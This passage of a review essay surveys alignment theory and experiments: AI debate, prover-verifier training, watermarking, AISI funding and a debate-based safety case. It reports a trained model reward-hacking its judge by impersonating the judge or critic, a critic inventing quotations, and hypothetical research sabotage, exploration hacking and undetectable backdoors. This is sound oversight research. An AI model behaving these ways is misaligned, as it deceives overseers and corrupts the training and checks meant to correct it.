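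The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The table gives the gain over consultancy in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and on wrong answers. The last column shows how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
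|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3. In the three successful pairings, judges mainly got better at rejecting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

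Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when the critic is better at checking than the judge and the judge tests what the critic says. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they added a set of mathematics problems and said that the judge needs a minimum level of ability for debate to help. The May paper, however, had found that the judge's raw ability did not predict where debate would help. Five pairings are too few to decide between these explanations.

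Further rounds of argument made almost no difference, although in theory each extra move makes debate more powerful. In the successful pairings, the verdict after the critic's first message matched the verdict after a full debate 94–99% of the time. The result is a good reason to add a critic, but it is not evidence that long debates can settle questions that a single objection can't.

### People as judges

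*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. Each person chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. By design, about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

With one judge per debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Guessing would give 50%, so debate corrected some mistaken beliefs but left people only slightly better than chance. The best result, 65.3%, came from weighted votes by groups of judges. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

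Results with AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Using debate to train a model

Irving and colleagues had proposed debate mainly as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used it to train a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The model plays two roles and learns from both. As Alice, it solves a problem, and as Bob, it criticises Alice's solution. A judge then decides whether Alice's final answer is right. The judge is a smaller Gemini model that solves about two thirds of the problems by itself and does not learn during the experiment. It votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining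 share.

The researchers compared this with training Alice on the judge's votes without Bob, and with training her on the correct answers. In the two runs with a judge, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

| What determined Alice's reward | Her best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| A judge who saw only her solution | 72.6% |
| A judge who also saw Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
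| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate's advantage at peak accuracy was only two percentage points, but the gap widened later in training. Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a form of reward hacking, so reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions included text that impersonated the judge or Bob. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. This would matter a great deal in practice, because developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

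Some of this stability might have come from slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A baseline at the same lower rate would help show how much of the effect came from debate.

Training did not make Bob honest. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded only when the judge rejected Alice's answer, and late in training he rarely conceded. When the judge was deliberately weakened, he often invented quotations from Alice's solution. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues capped his criticisms at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. They think models trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them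 in some way. In the 2018 proposal, both debaters could choose what to argue, so Bob would not have had to argue against Alice if he agreed with her.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train Bob alone. He learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he struggled to do so and improved only slowly. This counts somewhat against the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

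It is also unclear how much training the critic needs. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitates training by sampling many responses and favouring those the judge scores highest. On programming questions, favouring the judge's highest-scored solutions lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. But favouring the most damaging criticisms brought no clear further gain. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, partly because generating the debates cost about $500 per question.

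Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite from preliminary runs, in which critics that did not learn were no better than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible. Favouring the best of ten or twenty samples puts much less pressure on a judge than a long training run, and it can't teach a model a trick that works on every question. A fixed critic might therefore be enough when selecting among samples but not during long training.

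### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives odds on Alice's sub-claims instead of finding the flaw. They started with one-billion-parameter Llama models and later tried models with three and eight billion. The models debated questions about long passages, and a stronger model replaced the human judge. Neither side learned much. Alice's behaviour hardly changed, and her sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%.

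Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't translate into something models can learn, and that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment doesn't justify that conclusion. The models could barely break a claim into sensible parts, the debates were shallow, and obfuscation wasn't measured. Guan and Hou also trained Bob to give accurate probabilities, whereas in the original protocol his reward is the negative of Alice's. Brown-Cohen and Irving had suggested in 2025 that the protocol as written might be too restrictive for training, and that experimenters should instead try to preserve its main features, such as letting Alice choose which sub-claim to debate next.

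### Training a single prover

Other researchers have trained one prover to give answers that a verifier can check. In 2021, Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games, in which the prover sends a single message and the verifier accepts or rejects it. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained language models on this game in 2024, mainly to make their solutions easier for people to follow. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the helpful prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became harder to fool. But a single message is a certificate, so in theory this game can only handle problems in NP.

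Also in 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues developed a way to train models to prove that their own answers are correct. Only the prover is trained, and the verifier is a fixed, hand-written program. If the verifier is sound, a badly trained prover may fail to convince it of a right answer, but has little chance of getting a wrong one accepted. The method therefore keeps the guarantee of an interactive proof, but it works only for tasks where someone can write the verifier, which nobody can do for a claim like "this contract is fair".

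Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier learn too, using examples with known answers. They proved that, for problems that have an interactive proof, valid proof systems correspond to the stable outcomes of a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and each side is scored on the worst case rather than the average.

Hammond and Adam-Day's larger experiment used GPT-4o as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program matched a written description. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a difference of about seven characters. They compared several protocols against a verifier trained alone. Accuracy improved most, by around 11%, when the verifier could question either one prover over several rounds or two provers that couldn't communicate with each other. The number of programs that the verifier got wrong ten times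 out of ten was also lowest with two provers.

Part of this gain may have come from a weak baseline. At first, the verifiers learned only from their own correct guesses, which made the lone verifier too reluctant to accept programs. When the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the right answers, its accuracy rose a lot, while that of the interactive protocols changed little. The training also didn't use the worst-case methods from the theory, so the theorem does not guarantee that these verifiers are hard to fool.

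### How reliable does debate have to be?

In a 2025 discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving complained that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted experiments to aim for very high reliability instead of a significant gain over a baseline, because finding a significant gain takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving said that Barnes's own experiments had used this high standard, unlike some of the later ones.

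The 2026 experiments are also probably weak evidence about whether obfuscation is a serious problem for longer arguments. An obfuscated argument hides its flaw among many steps, but Bob made only one short criticism in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, and each debater in Carro and colleagues' study had three turns of up to 100 words. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their protocol.

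Jacob Pfau, who took part in the same discussion, cared more about the resources needed to improve on what models already do. He expected language models to carry over much of what they learn on checkable tasks to vaguer ones, and thought debate's practical value depends on the resources needed to make this transfer more reliable. Comparisons with a baseline help assess that, and a developer already training with an AI judge has good reason to care about Kenton and colleagues' result. But these comparisons can't show that a judge would be safe to rely on when nobody can check the answer.

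Barnes's standard is hard to meet with a few careful debates. If the judge got all of twenty debates right, researchers could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 14%. Small, deep experiments are better for finding out how debate fails, as Barnes and Christiano's experiments did in 2020. Measuring a very low error rate would take hundreds of debates of the same depth, which would be expensive with expert judges.

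### A watermark that reached a product

Watermarking is much easier to test than debate, since you can check directly whether a detector recognises marked text. Aaronson devised his scheme at OpenAI before ChatGPT came out. Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. His scheme keeps the probabilities the same but replaces the random choice with one that depends on a secret key.

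For each possible next word $i$, with probability $p_i$, a pseudorandom function computes a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 from the key and the preceding words. The model then picks the word with the largest value of

$$r_i^{1/p_i}.$$

Suppose "cat" has a probability of 75% and "dog" 25%, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.6. The rule gives values of about 0.40 for "cat" and 0.13 for "dog", so the model writes "cat". If the numbers were truly random, the rule would choose "cat" exactly 75% of the time. Someone without the key can't efficiently distinguish the numbers from random ones, so the watermark doesn't make the text noticeably worse.

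Someone with the key can recompute the number for each word in a document. These numbers average 0.5 in ordinary text and more in marked text, because words with larger numbers are more likely to be chosen. For choices like the one between "cat" and "dog", the average in marked text is about 0.63. With 200 such choices per document, fewer than one in a billion ordinary documents would reach that average. When only one next word is plausible, that word carries no signal because the model has no choice to make.

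OpenAI never used the watermarking scheme. According to Aaronson, one worry was that customers would dislike watermarking and switch to a competitor. Google DeepMind put what he calls an "extremely similar" method into Gemini as part of SynthID, its watermarking system. In late 2025, he complained that Google gave few people access to the detector, which made it of little use to colleagues who wanted to check whether students had written their own essays.

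The watermarking scheme works as the mathematics predicts because it needs no assumptions about how the model reasons or what people want. But a student can easily defeat it by asking for an essay in French and putting it through a translation program, which replaces the marked words. Aaronson would like to watermark the ideas themselves, so that the mark would survive translation and paraphrasing, but he doesn't yet know how to define such a watermark.

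## Which ideas changed what researchers work on, and which stayed isolated?

Google DeepMind put a watermark much like Aaronson's into Gemini, but watermarking has had little effect on alignment research. In his 2025 talk, Aaronson said colleagues in the field sometimes tell him that they care about stopping a superintelligence, not about stopping undergraduates from using ChatGPT to write their term papers. Other ideas have occupied alignment researchers for years without reaching any product. It therefore makes sense to look for several signs of influence:

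1. A funder pays for work on the idea.
2. An organisation hires people to pursue it.
3. Developers train models with it, or someone uses it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a stated setting.
4. Researchers outside theory take it up.
5. Researchers pose a problem differently because of it.

The table covers only what is public. AI companies don't publish everything they do in training, so "none known" is weak evidence.

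| Strand | Funding | Hiring | Use | Uptake outside theory | Changed problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | UK AISI, Coefficient Giving | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, UK AISI | Training experiments, one safety-case sketch | Many experiments | Can an honest debater afford to win? |
| Undetectable backdoors | On UK AISI's lists | None known | None known | A little | Can a defender catch or disarm a trigger she can't find in advance? |
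| Heuristic arguments | ARC, UK AISI's lists | ARC | A suggestion in the sketch | A little | Can an estimate from the weights beat sampling? |
| Learning theory | Some UK AISI grants | A few people | One bound in the sketch | A little | What carries over from training to new conditions? |
| Impossibility theorems | On a UK AISI reading list | None known | None known | None known | Little sign of change |
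| Watermarking | OpenAI | OpenAI, which hired Aaronson for other work | Gemini | Yes | Little sign of change |

### From gaps in an argument to grants

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the clearest case of theory influencing which research gets funded. Its alignment team published a research agenda in May 2025 that described how the team would choose problems. It would take a proposal for aligning AI, write out the safety case a developer would need, and mark the claims nobody could yet support. It would turn these gaps into self-contained problems in existing fields and pay specialists who were not yet working on alignment to solve them. The team argued that without this process, researchers struggle to see which results depend on which, and drift towards elegant or easy problems.

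The team wanted "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a training process will produce a system with some property given enough good data, training time and so on. It thought tests on current models might be too weak to establish safety and full formal verification might be too hard. It started with honesty and debate, while acknowledging that theory predicted debate would fail as it stood because of obfuscated arguments. The team also thought there were already enough problems for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment.

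The UK AISI then published lists of problems by discipline. Its list for complexity theory has 34 numbered problems. Ten are about finding better debate protocols, and seven more arise from prover-estimator debate, including how to tell whether two pieces of evidence are independent. Five concern backdoors. Only two concern heuristic arguments, but one of those is to prove the no-coincidence conjecture.

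UK AISI's *Research Areas in Information Theory and Cryptography* also includes the question of whether anyone can plant an undetectable backdoor without the special structure of a 2022 construction, whose network uses cosines. The 2026 theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues partly answers this question by covering deeper networks without that structure.

To pay for such work, AISI launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and awarded grants to 60 projects. By then it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and public bodies in Canada and Australia also back it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists complexity theory and cryptography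 among the fund's subjects, and states that OpenAI's money does not influence which projects are funded.

Two of the fund's expert advisers, Shafi Goldwasser and Boston University's Andrea Lincoln, are theoretical computer scientists. In her statement for UK AISI, Lincoln argued that provable guarantees suit alignment because a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward, so a model may come to exploit a weakness that ordinary testing missed.

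Several grants went to theorists. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the Alignment Project's support for their work on single-prover proofs. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more grants. Ben Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi leads a project on what data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying incentives for AI systems. In Canada, according to the research institute CIFAR, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is working on a statistical framework for the risk of rare events in language models. That risk is close to the quantity ARC tries to estimate from a network's weights.

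Theorists received only part of the £27 million, because the fund also supports cognitive science, economics and experiments. It is also unclear whether the money will continue. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*), but the AI Security Institute later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Total funding for alignment theory may still have risen, because Coefficient Giving's $160 million commitment to Resolution is several times larger than the whole fund.

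### A safety case that needs a theorem

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) applied AISI's method to one proposal in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research. The model might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. Developers send a question to the model in an offline data centre, where it spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would otherwise take one or two weeks of human labour. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre.

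Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case in which a company has trained a model through prover-estimator debate and keeps training it during use. Earlier safety case sketches for advanced AI had relied mainly on tests of what a model can do and whether safeguards can contain it. Buhl and colleagues say theirs was the first to use theory about training as its central evidence.

The argument has four main claims:

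| Claim | Evidence a developer would need | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game well | A proof that efficient good players exist, and signs that training has found them | Nobody knows how to show that the model hasn't held back |
| A model that plays well is right on nearly all questions | A proof about the protocol, and tests of human judges | Nobody has shown that the arguments are stable or that judges' shared biases are small enough |
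| The error rate stays low while the company uses the model | Continued training on its answers and actions | This works only if a few mistakes can't do great harm |
| Errors at that rate can't add up to a disaster | Limits on what the model can affect | Nobody can tell where human feedback fails, so developers must assume the worst about every error |

The gap in the first row is called exploration hacking. A model might avoid trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, Bob might never try an argument that exposes something he wants to hide, and the debate would look settled when it wasn't. Buhl and colleagues list six ideas for detecting this, including one that uses ARC's heuristic explanations, but they don't yet know how to detect it reliably.

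The third claim relies on a result from learning theory. Let $r$ be the most that any one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and $T$ the total number of decisions. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most on the order of

$$r\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

Ignoring the unknown constant, with $r=1$, $k=100$ and a million decisions, the bound is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. With 100 million decisions, it falls to 0.01 per decision. But if one decision could ruin the company, $r$ would be so large that the bound would not be reassuring. This is why the model works offline and developers keep resetting its data centre.

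As a further check, the developers hold several debates on the finished research paper and use it only if it passes every time. A false paper with a one in ten chance of passing each debate would pass three independent debates only once in a thousand attempts. But if it exploited a bias that all the judges share, it could pass every time.

Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can yet be turned into a strong argument for safety. They leave the evidence for stability blank. They also wrote before prover-estimator debate was published, and its main theorem later needed correcting. Aaronson's grant supports Jiawei Li, a theorist who helped correct it, according to the acknowledgements in Li and colleagues' paper.

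The sketch is only modest evidence of influence, because all four authors worked at AISI and no company is publicly known to have used it for a real system. Slightly more independent evidence comes from Irving, who observed that Anthropic's research agenda also identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

It is also hard to say how much debate has affected ordinary training. The Google DeepMind runs with a Gemini model were research experiments. Li and colleagues write that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has relied on a "debate-like" protocol, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. They cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The protocol does resemble debate, but a developer could easily think of adding a second critic without having heard of debate theory.

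### Was it the theorems or the people?

A sceptic could attribute much of debate's success to Irving's career rather than to any theorem. Irving helped to invent debate at OpenAI, then moved to DeepMind and later AISI, and researchers at both went on to work on it. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI tells applicants that the more detailed topics are not necessarily more important, since much of the difference in detail comes from what AISI and its collaborators had worked on. Another version of the notice gives debate as the example.

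The end of the fund's first phase fits this explanation too. Irving and several colleagues left to found Resolution in 2026, and AISI dropped its plan for a similar programme that year. AISI did not give a reason in its notice, so the two events may be unrelated.

Even the uptake outside theory is not fully independent of the theorists. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who has co-written much of the theory of debate since 2023, also co-authored the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

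Kosoy published her agenda in the same year as the debate paper, and it was at least as mathematical, but it seems to have had no comparable champion inside a large AI lab. Its main results still come from a small circle. This suggests that such a champion matters a great deal, but the comparison is imperfect because researchers can try a form of debate with any two language models, whereas nobody has turned Kosoy's theory into an agent that could compete with those models.

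Researchers' careers therefore explain quite well why AISI began with debate rather than another proposal, but not how the research changed afterwards. The theorems visibly affected those later changes.

The first effect was on what researchers count as success. In 2018, it was enough for debate to settle a hard question when the players were perfect. After the obfuscated-argument problem, theorists asked whether an honest debater could win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. In prover-estimator debate, the answer depended on stability, which then became a subject for experiments. AISI's agenda calls for tests, with both people and AI systems, of how much small changes affect the results of an oversight method. It also calls for a dataset that would show whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice.

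The second effect was to exclude most of the existing theoretical work on checking an untrusted machine's computations, much of which used only one prover. Under Irving and Marshall's rule, a result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid debate, but they accepted this rule and made it the specification for their own protocols. Holland and colleagues, who study a different problem, describe the rule as closely related to a major strand of research on how oversight scales.

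Writing the safety case also changed at least one person's priorities. A commenter on AISI's agenda expected debate to fail but thought many of the agenda's problems would be useful anyway. A team member replied that writing the safety case had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the alignment problem than before.

### How isolated is the rest?

Aaronson told AISI's workshop in October 2025 that progress in alignment had been "almost entirely empirical". He said researchers had learned a lot about training models on human ratings, provoking them to scheme and looking inside them, but mostly by trying things and writing papers "with a lot of bar charts in them". He feared that methods with no theory behind them might stop working on a superintelligence. Yet after several years he had no systematic answer to what theorists should do about it, only separate problems where theory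 had helped or might help.

This is strong testimony because Aaronson has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to find such uses for theory, so he has good reason to want them to exist.

Publication counts also suggest that theory is a small part of the field. An annual survey of technical AI safety, covering December 2024 to November 2025, lists these numbers of outputs:

| Topic | Outputs listed |
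|---|---|
| Debate | 6 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 4 |
| Heuristic explanations | 5 |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 6 |
| Sparse coding, which splits a network's activity into recognisable features | 44 |

The four theoretical topics together have fewer than half as many outputs as sparse coding alone. But the survey's compilers call it shallow. They weren't specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. Some papers appear under more than one topic, and one research group complained that the titles listed for its work were invented. The counts are reliable enough to show that theory is a small area, but not to rank debate against heuristic explanations.

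Both pieces of evidence also predate the Alignment Project's first grants in February 2026. The papers by Chen and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Lechner and colleagues appeared later that year. They show that more theorists have become involved, but they are theory papers, so they don't contradict Aaronson's complaint that theory has done little for practice.

Heuristic arguments have shaped one organisation, ARC, almost completely. It hires people to work on them, bases its goals on them and gives outside theorists problems that come from them. Elsewhere, people have taken up ARC's questions more than its methods. AISI asks for ways to estimate rare probabilities, whether or not they use sampling, and Jiang's project addresses the same risk but doesn't necessarily start from a network's weights. This focus on the questions is probably reasonable while ARC's best methods work only on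 shallow random networks.

The backdoor theorems changed how some theorists think about inspection. If no efficient test can find a hidden behaviour in the weights, a defender can still try to recognise the trigger when it arrives or make it harmless. Most of that work has stayed among cryptographers and ARC. One exception is Aaronson's suggestion that developers could use a backdoor as an off switch. A commenter on his talk pointed him to a new paper on the idea, *Password-Activated Shutdown Protocols for Misaligned Frontier Agents*, by Williams and colleagues.

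Broad impossibility theorems have had the least effect, probably because they give researchers little to do next. For example, nobody building a particular system needs a checker that works on every program, so a proof that no such checker exists doesn't change their work. AISI recommends Nayebi's work to people who want new ways of understanding how hard alignment is, but it lists no specific problems under that heading. Li and colleagues' lower bound is also an impossibility theorem, but theorists can see which assumption they would have to give up to get around it, namely that people can learn about human judgement only by asking questions.

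Learning theory is harder to classify as influential or isolated. It supplies the bound in the safety case, and AISI has a separate list of learning-theory problems, but the theory has not given developers of language models a method for making a model safe under new conditions. Lechner and colleagues argue that learning should be central to any investigation of scalable oversight. They have a good case, because most debate theorems assume debaters who already play well.

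### What alignment gave to theory

Theorists have probably gotten more new problems from alignment than developers have gotten usable methods from theorists. The basic idea of debate already existed in complexity theory. Li and colleagues point out that a 1981 paper on alternating machines contained the idea of powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied competing provers in 1997, and Ran Canetti and colleagues used them in 2013 to check computations a client had outsourced.

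In alignment, the verifier has to consult people whose judgement nobody can formally specify, the debaters have limited computing power, and neither debater can be much stronger than the other. With these added conditions, some famous results no longer apply and old questions are open again.

Yael Tauman Kalai and Goldwasser had helped develop the theory of delegating computations to an untrusted machine, in which the computation has an exact definition. When Kalai returned to the subject with Chen and Xi, part of the computation consisted of questions to people. A standard technique lets a verifier check a long record by reading a few entries, provided the verifier has a reliable copy. Here only the prover has the record, and each question in it may depend on earlier answers, so the prover could change the record during the check. For the version that holds against provers with unlimited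 computing power, Kalai, Chen and Xi had to make the prover commit to each layer of questions and answers in advance.

In other cases, alignment researchers found a new use for existing mathematics. Li and colleagues took fractional block sensitivity from query complexity, where theorists had studied it for other reasons. They note that earlier results already imply a lower bound of the same size when the questions at the bottom of the argument are independent. They added a protocol for debate and a proof in the form that debate needs. Alignment research also raised the new question of whether some milder assumption about people would allow a better protocol.

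The no-coincidence conjecture and Neyman's question about digests of a training run also came from alignment. Economists have found new questions too. Bergemann and Morris's project includes "memory design", the study of what a designer can achieve by choosing what an AI system remembers and forgets. According to UK AISI, this may make it possible to shape behaviour in ways that aren't available when all the participants are human.

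### If machines can prove the theorems

AI systems settled several long-standing questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so alignment theorists may soon be able to get proofs with little effort. How much this helps depends on how many of their problems are stated precisely enough for a proof.

Some of AISI's questions are stated exactly, or nearly so. AISI asks whether one factor can be removed from the bound on the estimator's size in prover-estimator debate, which is an exact question. It also asks whether some natural class of functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, which is exact except for the word "natural".

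Other problems on the lists lack definitions. Nobody has a satisfactory formal account of when two pieces of evidence in ordinary language are independent, or of when a model that could give many equally good answers is choosing among them innocently. AISI acknowledged in its 2025 agenda that many of its open problems were not yet concrete enough to work on. Similarly, a machine could supply the two proofs in the safety case's first two claims, but it couldn't prove that real judges have few shared biases or that arguments about AI research are usually stable.

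Aaronson suggested in his talk that defining the goal exactly might be "like, 90% of the problem". If that is roughly right, making proofs effortless would speed up only the remaining 10%.

This may be too pessimistic, because proofs also help people find flaws in definitions. The 2022 definition of an undetectable backdoor lacked a measure of usefulness, which Bogdanov and colleagues published four years later. A theorist who could ask a machine for the strongest attack on each new construction might have noticed the problem much sooner, though she would still have had to recognise that usefulness was the missing property.

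AISI's first attempt to define honesty raises the same difficulty. Roughly, a debater is honest if no small program with access to the same abilities could tell its correct results from its incorrect ones much better than chance. So a debater that wrongly claims a range contains no factors of a large number could count as honest if it had no feasible way to know better. A machine could work out which debate protocols satisfy this definition, but people would have to decide whether the definition describes the honesty they want.
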